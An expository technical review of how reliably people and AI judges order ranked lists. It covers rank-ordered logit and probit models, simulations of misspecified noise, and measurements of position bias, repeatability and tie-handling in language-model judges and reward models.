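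*Exploring scale effects of best/worst rank ordered choice data* (Scarpa, Notaro and colleagues, 2009) tested how reliably people rank, using 107 visitors to an Alpine valley in Italy. Each visitor completed 16 rankings, in best–worst order, of four policies for maintaining mountain pastures and a fifth option, abandoning them. The team then analysed every ranking as four choices from the top down and estimated a scale for each of the four.

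The second and third choices were significantly noisier than the last choice, between the fourth option and the worst. Once the model allowed for differences in taste, the first choice was about as reliable as the last. However, the interviewers always asked about the middle options last, so the extra noise could come from the order of the questions rather than the options themselves. Scarpa and colleagues also judged the method favourably in the 2011 journal version.

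Other evidence suggests that people choose the worst option less reliably than the best. In the fruit experiment, choices of the worst product had a lower scale than choices of the best. Another experiment asked one group only for the best option, a second only for the worst and a third for both. Choices of the worst were noisier and implied different preferences, and people who answered both questions were less consistent. In the Stockholm rankings, which people made without best–worst questions, reliability did not clearly recover at the bottom either. The mean scale was 0.22 at both the sixth and eighth ranks.

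Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst*, compared three models on three datasets. One model kept the coefficients the same across stages, one rescaled them all together at each stage, and one estimated them separately for each stage. In all three datasets, both the coefficients and the amount people would pay for an improvement varied across stages. Rescaling cannot account for the variation in what people would pay, because it multiplies the price and quality coefficients by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

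In one survey, people answered best–worst questions and also repeatedly chose the best remaining option. The two formats produced very similar rankings. Giergiczny and colleagues attribute the differences in estimated willingness to pay to the models used to analyse the answers, not to people's behaviour. The reversibility paradox makes their explanation plausible.

The experiments do not all agree. Giergiczny and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hawkins and others, which found that best and worst choices mirrored each other and fitted a single scale of value. By contrast, *Two for the price of one* (2022) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to answer best–worst questions, choose the best two options or rank all the options. First choices differed from second choices, and preferences differed between the three methods, both by more than noise could explain.

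These results only partly support pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest. People may identify the worst option more reliably than they order the middle, but they may judge the best and the worst by different criteria. An annotator might, for example, pick the best answer for its depth and the worst for a factual error.

### People who can order only part of a list

A single scale for each rank describes the average respondent, but some people may order the whole list carefully while others know only their favourite. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, allow for this with a model that divides people into classes by how many options, $k$, they can rank by preference. Someone in class $k$ follows the Plackett–Luce model for the first $k$ choices and orders the rest at random.

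The analyst does not know who belongs to which class and so adds up the possibilities, where $p_k$ is the share of people in class $k$:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} p_k \left[\prod_{s=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(v_s)}{\sum_{j=s}^{K} \exp(v_j)}\right] \frac{1}{(K-k)!}$$

The last factor is the probability of one particular order of the remaining $K-k$ options when all orders are equally likely. In the running example of responses A to E, someone who can rank only the best two produces the correct order with probability $0.64 \times 0.64 \times \tfrac{1}{6}$, or about 7%, compared with 20% for someone who can rank all five.

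The model's class shares and values are estimated together, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many ranks to keep. Van Dijk, Fok and Paap (2007), in an earlier version with the same title, report simulations and an application to real data. When at least some people could rank, the estimates were clearly more precise than those from best choices alone, and people who could not rank did not bias them. The real data, described in Quantargo's *Ranked data for gaming platforms*, are rankings of six gaming platforms by 91 Dutch respondents. Someone who has never used one of the platforms may well have no real opinion about where to rank it.

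Under the model, when the options have similar values, the estimated scale at a given stage is roughly the share of people who are still ranking by preference. The Stockholm scale of 0.22 at the last stage could therefore mean that everyone had become much noisier, or that about a fifth of the commuters were still ranking as carefully as at the start while the rest were guessing. In the first case, an analyst should give less weight to everyone's lower ranks, but in the second it would be better to find the careful rankers and use their whole lists.

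### Why the coefficients might differ

Tests can show that coefficients differ across ranks, but the difference could have several causes. People may get tired or have little incentive to order options they dislike. They may also not know some of the options, or apply different criteria further down the list. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) starts from the last possibility in modelling families' rankings of schools. One of its two approaches estimates separate coefficients for different ranks while keeping those of neighbouring ranks similar, and the other lets the choice at each rank depend on the schools already chosen. Such models treat the lower ranks as informative, but about something slightly different from the top ranks.

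Differences between people can also look like growing noise, as Allison and Christakis mention in a footnote. For example, suppose half of the annotators value response B at 3 and responses A and C at 0, while the other half value all three equally. Everyone follows the Plackett–Luce model with a constant scale of 1. In the first choice, B wins 62% of the time and C wins 19%, so the odds of B against C are about 3.3 to 1.

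About 88% of the annotators who chose A first belong to the indifferent half, because most of those who like B chose B first. When the A-first group makes its second choice, it picks B over C only 55% of the time, or at odds of about 1.2 to 1. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the same values would estimate a scale of 0.18 for the second stage, even though no annotator had become less careful.

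Models that let tastes vary between people can reduce this problem, but differences in taste may be hard to tell apart from differences in ranking ability. *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data* (Vijfvinkel, 2017), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Fok, compared a model of differing tastes with the model of differing ranking ability. The two models led to contradictory conclusions about which difference was present, in both simulated and real data.

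In the Alpine survey, letting tastes vary between people improved the log-likelihood by 817 units, compared with 66 for letting the scale vary by stage. The second and third choices were still significantly noisier than the last. In the fruit experiment, too, the coefficients remained unstable after allowing for different tastes. Differences in taste are therefore a large part of what a simple model counts as noise, but they did not explain all the differences between ranks in these two surveys. Neither result rules out a wrong assumption about the distribution of the noise, which can make coefficients shrink at lower ranks even when people rank every option with equal care.

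## Simulations that test whether the lower ranks are really noisier

Yan and Yoo tested the usual interpretation of the surveys by simulating people who rank every option with equal care. Each simulated person forms one noisy impression of every option and sorts the options by it. When the noise has the Gumbel distribution that the Plackett–Luce model assumes, the estimated coefficients are the same at every depth. With other distributions of the same variance, the coefficients shrink as the analyst adds lower ranks. *Misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed and the actual noise distribution, can therefore produce the pattern that many researchers had blamed on tired or indifferent respondents.

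### Three options with uniform noise

Yan and Yoo's worked example has three options, A, B and C, with true values of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. The noise is uniform, so every number between −2.221 and 2.221 is equally likely. Its variance is the same as that of standard Gumbel noise, which means that only the shape of the noise is wrong. They calculated the true probability of each ranking, and did the same for normal noise:

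| Ranking | Uniform noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 44/96 = 0.458 | 0.483 |
| A > C > B | 20/96 = 0.208 | 0.203 |
| B > A > C | 20/96 = 0.208 | 0.203 |
| B > C > A | 5/96 = 0.052 | 0.043 |
| C > A > B | 5/96 = 0.052 | 0.043 |
| C > B > A | 2/96 = 0.021 | 0.023 |

With uniform noise, A comes first in 64 cases out of 96, B in 25 and C in 7. An analyst who records only the best choice and sets C's value to zero has two values to estimate and two independent probabilities to match. The logit formula can match both exactly, and with enough data the estimates approach

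$$\hat v_A = \ln\frac{64}{7} \approx 2.213, \qquad \hat v_B = \ln\frac{25}{7} \approx 1.273$$

B's value is about 15% too high. The formula still returns the true choice probabilities of 0.667, 0.260 and 0.073 from these estimates, because the estimated values absorb the error in the noise distribution. Yan and Yoo note that the match is exact only because each option has its own free value. When the analyst builds values from a few attributes, the fitted probabilities are usually only close to the true ones.

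A full ranking has six possible outcomes, and so five independent probabilities, but the analyst still has only two values to adjust. The estimates now approach 1.845 and 0.882, which are 17% and 31% lower than before. They no longer reproduce the choice probabilities, giving A a 0.649 chance of coming first instead of 0.667, and C a 0.103 chance instead of 0.073.

The second choices explain the compromise:

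| First choice | Second choice | True share | Share predicted from the best-choice estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B over C | 69% | 78% |
| B | A over C | 80% | 90% |
| C | A over B | 71% | 72% |

Among people who put A or B first, the better of the two remaining options is ranked second about ten percentage points less often than the logit formula predicts. An analyst who fitted a separate scale for the second choice would estimate it at about 0.65 and might conclude that people's second choices were much noisier, even though each person ranked all the options from a single set of impressions.

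Normally distributed noise has the same effect. The estimates approach 2.326 and 1.304 when based on the best choice, and 1.974 and 0.952 when based on the full ranking. With the full-ranking estimates, the predicted chance that A comes first is 0.667, below the true 0.686.

The full ranking can still be the better source when only relative values matter, as when a developer tunes $\beta$ to suit the reward scale. In this example, the true gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. With uniform noise, estimates from the best choices put the A-B gap at 0.74 times the B-C gap, while estimates from the full rankings put it at 1.09 times, which is closer to the true ratio of 1.

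### Why later choices look noisier

The likely cause is the Gumbel distribution's longer right tail. First place depends mostly on high noise terms, and the lower places depend mostly on low ones. Symmetric noise has fewer extreme high values than Gumbel noise, so first choices look unusually consistent. It also has more extreme low values, so the order at the bottom looks unusually erratic.

The uniform-noise rankings support this explanation when read from the worst option up. C comes last in 64 cases, B in 25 and A in 7, the same counts as the first choices in reverse order. When C comes last, A beats B only 69% of the time. Read this way, the choice of the worst option looks reliable and the choice between the two best looks noisy.

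Researchers could apply the same check to existing surveys by analysing each ranking both from best to worst and from worst to best. If people order the lower ranks carelessly, those ranks should look noisy either way. If the apparent noise moves to the top ranks when the direction changes, the assumed distribution is a more likely cause. Differences in taste could produce a similar pattern, so the check alone can't identify the cause.

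### Simulated surveys

Yan and Yoo also simulated surveys of realistic size, drawing 10,000 samples for each setting. They used five noise distributions with equal variance: Gumbel, uniform, normal, logistic and a two-peaked mixture of two normal distributions. For each sample they estimated the coefficients at every depth, tested whether the ranks could be pooled, and fitted the model that gives each rank its own scale.

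In one experiment, 500 people ranked five options with three attributes. The results for the first attribute, whose true coefficient is 1, were:

| Noise | Coefficient from best choices | Coefficient from full rankings | Apparent scale of the fourth choice | Samples in which the test rejected pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 5% |
| Uniform | 1.08 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 96% |
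| Normal | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 95% |
| Logistic | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 94% |
| Two-peaked mixture | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 100% |

The test should reject pooling in 5% of samples when people rank consistently and the model is right, and it does so with Gumbel noise. With the other distributions, it nearly always rejects pooling, even though every simulated person ranks consistently. Yan and Yoo argue that the test is better understood as a test of independence from irrelevant alternatives, an assumption that does not hold in those cases.

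With normal noise, the estimated coefficient starts too high and shrinks as lower ranks are added. Best choices alone overstate it by about 10%, the top two ranks happen to get it right at 1.00, and full rankings understate it by about 10%. The lower ranks also make the estimate more precise, even though the model is wrong. The standard deviation falls from 0.116 with best choices to 0.062 with full rankings. After adjusting for the difference in the size of the estimates, best choices alone would need about 2.4 times as many people to match the relative precision of full rankings.

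Another experiment used attributes and coefficients from a real survey about electricity suppliers and added simulated noise. With normal noise, the estimated average coefficient for a well-known supplier fell from 1.151 using only the best choice to 1.014 using the top two ranks and 0.916 using the full ranking of four. The true value was 1.055. Its ratio to the price coefficient changed much less, from 1.73 to 1.63, against a true ratio of 1.66.

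### How much of the surveys' decline this could explain

The Stockholm bus rankings had nine options, more than any of these simulations, but the effect of normally distributed noise on such a list can be calculated. If nine noise terms are drawn and sorted, the highest lies on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean of the other eight, the second highest lies 1.28 above the mean of the seven below it, and the eighth lies only 0.55 above the ninth. If the options have nearly equal values, the scale that an analyst using a logit model would estimate for each choice is proportional to these distances. It would fall from 1 at the first choice to 0.76 at the second and 0.33 at the eighth, even if respondents made every choice with equal care.

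For four options, the same calculation gives 0.70 and 0.53 for the second and third choices. Yan and Yoo's electricity simulation showed a smaller decline, to 0.75 and 0.59, which fits their finding that the effect weakens as differences in value grow relative to the noise.

In Stockholm, the average scale fell to 0.63 at the second choice and 0.22 at the eighth. Misspecification could therefore account for much of that decline, though probably not all, since the bus services differed in value. It explains the changes in relative coefficients less well. In the electricity simulation, the supplier's importance relative to price changed by less than a tenth between the best choice and the full ranking, whatever the noise, whereas in the bus survey some relative coefficients more than doubled once the model gave each rank its own scale.

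### Replacing the logit with a probit

If Gumbel noise is the wrong assumption, an analyst can assume normal noise instead. The *rank-ordered probit* does this for the whole ranking at once:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = P(u_1 > u_2,\; u_2 > u_3,\; \dots,\; u_{K-1} > u_K)$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of response $y_i$ plus its noise. Ranking five responses requires four inequalities to hold together, so the ranking's probability is the probability that four normally distributed differences are all positive. The model does not split the ranking into stages, and it avoids the reversibility paradox. The noise terms can also be correlated and have different variances. Computing the probability requires a multidimensional integral that is hard to evaluate for long lists, although approximations now make this easier.

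In *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach to Understanding Level*, Nair, Astroza and colleagues (2017) fitted a rank-ordered probit model to answers from 1,365 adults in the Puget Sound region of Washington State, who rated their interest in four uses of self-driving cars: a taxi with a backup driver, a taxi without one, ownership and car sharing. They converted the ratings into rankings and imposed no order on tied options. Ties were common, since only 3.8% of people gave four different ratings and 64% used just two levels. The estimated correlation between the noise terms of the two taxi options was 0.79, whereas the Plackett–Luce model treats all noise terms as independent.

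The 2017 study did not compare estimates at different depths, but Nair, Bhat and colleagues (2019) addressed attenuation directly in *On the Use of Probit-Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*. They conclude that the probit makes better use of ranking data, and that coefficients may fall because the logit is misspecified rather than because ranking takes mental effort.

In 2017 Nair and colleagues gave another reason for attenuation, which they credited to Yan and Yoo. They argued that people become indifferent among the remaining options, whose values lie close together, so the coefficients will shrink in any model that splits a ranking into choices. This conflicts with the Gumbel simulations, where the model also splits the ranking but the coefficients do not shrink.

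Horse races produce rankings that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Racing researchers call the Plackett–Luce formula the Harville model and use it to predict the lower places from each horse's chance of winning. In *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, Lo and Bacon-Shone cite earlier work in which models based on normal or gamma-distributed running times fitted particular racing data better than the Harville model did. According to *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting*, the data came from Hong Kong, Japan and the Meadowlands track in the United States. The mental effort of ranking cannot explain this result, although a jockey with no chance of winning may stop trying.

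### Estimators that assume no noise distribution

A probit can be misspecified too. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, simulated people who differed in how noisy they were overall. The probit was correct in every other respect, yet its estimate of one coefficient was off by 37% to 45%.

Their own method, the *generalized maximum score* estimator, does not assume a particular distribution. It finds the coefficients that put as many pairs of options as possible, across all the rankings, in the reported order. With full rankings, the main condition is that the more valuable option in any pair is ranked higher more than half the time. This allows people to differ in taste and noisiness, and allows judgements of some options to be noisier than judgements of others.

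A top-k ranking requires stronger assumptions than a full ranking because it leaves some pairs unordered. Suppose 40% of annotators rank a divisive response first, while the other 60% rank it last and split their first choices evenly between two solid responses. The divisive response gets the most first places, 40% against 30% each, but it loses to each of the others in 60% of rankings. First choices alone would make it look like the most valuable response, while full rankings also include the comparisons it lost.

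In one simulation where judgements of some options were noisier than judgements of others, the new estimator's bias was about 22% using only the best choice, 8% using the top two ranks and almost zero using the full ranking of four. In settings where its assumptions were only approximately right, a logit model that allowed for varying tastes had a small bias with best choices but a bias of more than 13% with full rankings. So whether lower ranks help or harm depends partly on the method of analysis.

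In exchange for this flexibility, the basic estimator needs eight times as much data to halve its error, compared with four times for an ordinary one, and at least one attribute that varies continuously over a wide range. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) shows a similar trade-off with a different flexible method. When the noise was Gumbel but the Plackett–Luce model had the wrong formula for the values, it still did better than the flexible method with 500 observations. The two were close at 2,000, and the flexible method was ahead on all four measures at 10,000.

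### Data that could separate the two explanations

Yan and Yoo's simulations show that attenuation alone is not evidence of careless ranking. They do not show that real people order the bottom of a list well, because the simulated people were careful by design. Real respondents could both be careless and have non-Gumbel noise.

In 2014 Yan and Yoo suggested using a robust estimator as a test, since its results should stay the same however many ranks it uses if people rank consistently. Hausman and Ruud had tried an early version in 1987 and found some evidence that the results were stable. But by 2019 Yan and Yoo thought that a fair test still required a method that is equally robust however many ranks it uses, whereas theirs tolerates more kinds of noise when it has full rankings. Their method also estimates only the relative sizes of coefficients. If people judged poor options by the same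 criteria but with more noise, the better option would still win most pairs and these relative sizes would not change. Stable results would therefore be better evidence against changed criteria than against extra noise.

A more direct test would randomly assign some annotators to rank all five responses and others to compare only D with E. If annotators form one impression of each response and sort by it, D would beat E equally often in both groups, whatever the distribution of the noise. If D beat E 73% of the time alone but only 60% of the time within the rankings, the longer task would have made the judgement less reliable. The count must include every ranking, even those in which D or E placed high, because counting only rankings where both came last would reintroduce the selection effect from the three-option example. The test could not prove that fatigue was the cause, because seeing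 A, B and C might also change how annotators judge D and E.

Responses with a known order would help to distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes. A researcher could write five versions of an answer that differ only in having zero to four factual errors, then count how often annotators reverse neighbouring versions. More reversals at the bottom would not by themselves show carelessness, because the fourth error may matter less to readers than the first. The researcher could account for this by also showing each pair alone and comparing how often annotators reverse it there and in the full ranking.

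Researchers could also ask the same people to rank the same responses again, after a delay and in a new display order. Comparing each person's second ranking only with their first avoids counting stable differences in taste as noise. Responses of similar value will swap places more often at any rank, so researchers would need to compare upper and lower pairs with similar gaps in value. People may seem more reliable than they are if they remember their earlier answers or follow a simple rule, such as preferring longer responses. Memory is less of a problem with AI judges, which can rank the same responses many times in separate sessions.

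## Measurements of reliability in reward models and AI judges

Many of the rankings used in training now come from reward models and AI judges. Tiredness, boredom and a lack of interest in poor options are the usual explanations for people's noisy lower ranks, but they don't apply directly to software. Reward models and judges also make errors, however, and these could be unevenly spread between the top and bottom of a list.

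### Errors that repetition removes and errors that it leaves

An AI judge can rank the same responses differently when a developer runs the same prompt twice, because language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution. A reward model has no such step, so it returns the same score every time. Its noise is the fixed difference between the score it gives a response and the score that people's preferences would justify. This error looks random only across many responses.

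Suppose a judge puts the worse of two responses first with probability $p$. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, split this error rate into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a judge gets a pair wrong in a fraction $p$ of runs, its expected error is the sum of squared bias, $p^2$, and variance, $p(1-p)$, which measures how much the runs disagree. When $p$ is 0.3, these are 0.09 and 0.21. A majority vote over many runs will then almost always give the right order, but if $p$ is 0.7 it will almost always give the wrong one. For a reward model, $p$ is either 0 or 1, so there is no variance to remove.

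Buvanesh and colleagues had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, judge their own answers to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, with 128 answers per problem. They repeated each scoring procedure 20 times. As they spent more computation on judging, the variance generally kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Even their best method chose a correct answer on average 14.3 percentage points less often than the 128 answers included one.

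An AI judge starts each prompt afresh, so fatigue doesn't build up across prompts, but a long list may still be harder to judge than a short one. On the programming problems, putting eight answers into one prompt increased the bias. The experiment compared correct answers with incorrect ones, so it can't show whether the extra errors fell mainly on the lower ranks.

### What evenly spread errors would look like

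A scorer that is equally accurate at every level of quality can still make more mistakes in some parts of a ranking than in others. The following calculations rest on simple assumptions, not measurements.

If the quality of five responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their average positions from best to worst are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. The best two are 0.67 apart, as are the worst two, while neighbours in the middle are 0.50 apart. A scorer whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1 correctly orders two responses 0.67 apart 68% of the time and two responses 0.50 apart 64% of the time. The top and bottom pairs are therefore equally easy to order, and neighbours in the middle are slightly harder.

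In real sets of responses, the gaps in quality are often uneven. On an easy prompt, four responses might have values of 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4, while a fifth fails badly and has a value of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a scale of 1, the best response beats the second-best only 55% of the time, but the fourth beats the failure 92% of the time. On a hard prompt that only one response answers correctly, the best response is easy to identify, but the failures are difficult to rank. A study that counts errors by rank therefore has to account for the gaps in quality, or its results will mostly reflect how hard its prompts were.

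Choosing by score has another effect at both ends. Write each score as quality plus error, $s = q + e$, with both parts independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \tfrac{s}{2}$$

where all three are measured from their averages. Half of the highest score's excess is error. In a set of five, the top score is on average 1.64 above the mean, but the response that earned it is only 0.82 above the mean in quality, while the best response available is at 1.16. The lowest score is a mirror image, since the response that received it is not as bad as it looks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is twice the true gap, which may help to explain why performance falls in some training experiments that use highest–lowest pairs.

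### How often AI judges change their verdicts

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested the consistency of 17 judges on pairs of responses from two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has open-ended chat questions, and JudgeBench, which has harder pairs where one answer is objectively correct. It measured agreement between repeated runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also counted how often the verdict changed when the two responses swapped places in the prompt. Six of the judges show the range:

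| Judge | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, MT-Bench | Repeat agreement, JudgeBench | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.947 | 5.2% | 0.920 | 11.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 9.6% | 0.840 | 22.7% |

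Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts more consistently than any other judge on MT-Bench, yet swapping the order of the responses changed nearly a fifth of its verdicts there and more than a third on JudgeBench. High repeat agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. If a developer always shows the responses in the same order, a preference for the first position produces the same error in every run. Shuffling the order turns at least part of this bias into variance, which averaging can reduce.

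Developers can also make a judge's scores more repeatable by lowering its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 11 judges that scored essays and found that 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores came from running the judges at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0. The change in temperature shifted a judge's average harshness or leniency by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a temperature of 0 makes a judge look steadier without correcting this bias.

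Other studies report much lower repeatability. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), alpha over three runs on MT-Bench was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses ten times each, and even the most stable judges matched their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. The models, tasks and settings differ too much to tell how much of the gap comes from newer judges.

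Small changes in individual ratings can change the ranking substantially. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed a cosmetic ordering in the judges' scoring instructions and compared the rankings before and after. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.65 and 0.85. If there are no ties, 8% to 18% of pairs switched order. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge that scored most of the responses for the LLM-jp-4 preference pairs, the top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

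### Inconsistency that isn't simple noise

Averaging repeated verdicts works best if a judge has one underlying order and adds independent noise to it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether seven open models behave this way. Each model repeatedly chose between every pair of items in four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life).

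Chawla and colleagues' test uses a property of random utility models with independent noise from one distribution. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the models they tested broke this rule significantly more often than any single noisy ordering could explain. The violations remained significant for every model and task when they held the prompt wording and presentation order fixed. A mixture of several internally consistent orderings often predicted the choices better.

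None of the four tasks was to compare answers to a prompt, so the result may not fully apply to judging responses. If it does, repeated rankings from one judge resemble pooled rankings from annotators with different tastes, and a falling scale should be interpreted as cautiously as in a survey.

### Are the top ranks steadier than the bottom ones?

*Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) directly compares the two ends. Seven language models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each set of seven responses five times at a temperature of 0. Each time, the responses appeared in a random order, and GPT-4 had to discuss them in an order that was also random.

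Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five of GPT-4's rankings, whereas 20.2% of the bottom responses came last in all five. If the rankings were random, the same response would come first all five times on about 0.04% of prompts, so GPT-4's choices of both the best and the worst response were far from random. If all prompts were alike and the runs were independent, these percentages would imply that the best response came first 61% of the time and the worst came last 73% of the time.

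This is the opposite of the usual survey result, in which the first choice was the most reliable. Differences in response quality could explain it, although the seven models' average rank points don't suggest that last place was easy to pick. GPT-4's own responses were well ahead, with 26.8 points out of a possible 35 against 21.5 for the runner-up, while the two lowest models were close together at 16.6 and 15.9. But these averages can hide failures on individual prompts. Devine had added a criterion about answering naturally in the expected language because some models reply to non-English prompts in English, and such a reply would be easy to rank last.

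The result also measures how repeatable GPT-4's rankings were, not how accurate. GPT-4 might have put the same response last five times for a bad reason, and its own responses were among those it ranked. Newer judges have since overtaken it and are much less sensitive to presentation order, but there is no comparable figure for them.

### Judges' errors by level of quality

Work on search engines comes closer to measuring accuracy at different levels of quality. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took passages that human assessors had graded for relevance to a search query and divided them into best, acceptable and unacceptable. They then paired passages from different levels and showed each pair in both orders to four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters).

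When the order of the two passages was swapped, the models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of pairs. They chose the worse passage in both orders on only 4% to 10%. Contradictions were more common when the quality levels were harder to tell apart, as with best and acceptable, but they still occurred on nearly a third of the pairs in which a best passage was compared with an unacceptable one. The models' stated probabilities were of little use for spotting contradictions, because on about three quarters of the contradictory pairs the models gave their choice a probability above 95% in both orders.

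When the same models graded passages one at a time, they gave 45% to 67% of them a higher grade than the human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. They often graded irrelevant passages as slightly or moderately relevant, so a useless passage and a marginal one can get the same grade.

With ordinary chat responses, ratings seem to bunch at the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes judges' generous ratings to most responses looking strong when seen alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response above the rejected one in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B in only 16.9%. Many of the remaining pairs were presumably ties. In both settings, the information lost depends on where most responses fall on the scale, so the same judge could fail to separate the best responses in one dataset and the worst in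 another.

*Process reward models*, which score each step in a chain of reasoning, can also be better at accepting correct steps than at catching incorrect ones, or the reverse. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of incorrect ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 52% and caught 74%. These results depend on the score at which a model accepts a step. A stricter threshold would catch more incorrect steps and reject more correct ones without changing the order of the scores, so the figures are weak evidence about how well the models rank steps.

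### Different scores for equally good responses

When two responses are equally good, an accurate scorer should give them nearly the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to do so *oversensitivity*. In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 scored "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Robert Farah" at −19.3, although both men won titles there that year. "Jack Sock", who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

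Four reward models were tested on prompts with several correct answers, taken from the Ties part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The models scored correct responses above incorrect ones in 93% to 99% of comparisons, but they gave equal scores to responses of equal quality in only 35% to 45%. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

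A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose the error is uniformly distributed and always smaller than half the gap between two levels of quality. A better response then always gets a higher score, so the reward model is perfectly accurate on any benchmark that compares different levels. Within a level, the order depends entirely on the error. If two scores count as equal when they differ by less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the gap between levels, the share of equally good pairs that the model treats as equal is

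$$\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

which is only 19% for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

A full ranking orders responses even when they are equally good, so some of its pairs carry no information about quality. If three of five responses are equally good and the other two equally bad, six of the ten pairs compare a good response with a bad one, and the other four have an arbitrary order. Human annotators differ in their arbitrary choices, which therefore tend to average out. A reward model makes these choices in the same way each time, often because of some feature of the response, and a language model can learn that feature during training.

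Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this by training reward models on preferences of which a tenth or a fifth favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When the share was a fifth, language models trained on the raw scores hedged heavily and followed instructions less well. Simple averaging does not remove the error either. Scoring each response four times, with small random changes inside the reward model, and averaging the results did not make the model better at recognising equal responses.

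Their remedy is to group responses with similar scores and give each group a single score, so that those responses count as ties. For a reward model called GRM, this raised the share of equal responses recognised as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered accuracy in distinguishing correct and incorrect responses from 97% to 83%. For Skywork V1, the share recognised as equal rose from 42% to 53%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The measure of equal responses combines pairs of correct responses with pairs of incorrect ones, so it can't show whether arbitrary differences are more common at the top or bottom of a ranking.

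Some developers keep only pairs with a large difference in score, hoping to remove such arbitrary preferences. This doesn't remove mistakes where the wrong response leads by a wide margin. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) examined a Bradley–Terry reward model that put 433 benchmark pairs in the wrong order. The wrong response led by 3.8 points on average and by as many as 20. A lead of 3.8 means the model gave the wrong order a probability of about 98%. A second model, trained on the same data with a loss that allows for degrees of preference, made 282 mistakes with an average lead of 0.5. Part of the drop in average lead may come from a narrower range of scores.

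### Errors among the highest scores

Researchers know more about the top of the ranking than the rest because of *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Errors at the top are also thought to do the most harm in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the main danger is failing to distinguish excellent responses from great ones.

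In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge chose the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help rank responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

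If scores and quality are normally distributed, the selection effect predicts that the share of the possible improvement achieved equals the correlation within a prompt. That would be 27% here, close to the measured 21%. The judge's coarse scores also tied in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly instead of rating each one, the share rose to 61%.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looked for reward models that give their highest scores to worse-than-average responses. It used public data with 32 responses per prompt and compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average for the prompt. In 59 of 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top four were at least as accurate as the average. The six exceptions all came from one task, writing short programs, and involved six of the 13 reward models. With three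 of those six models, choosing the highest-scoring of the 32 responses gave a correct program 8 to 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

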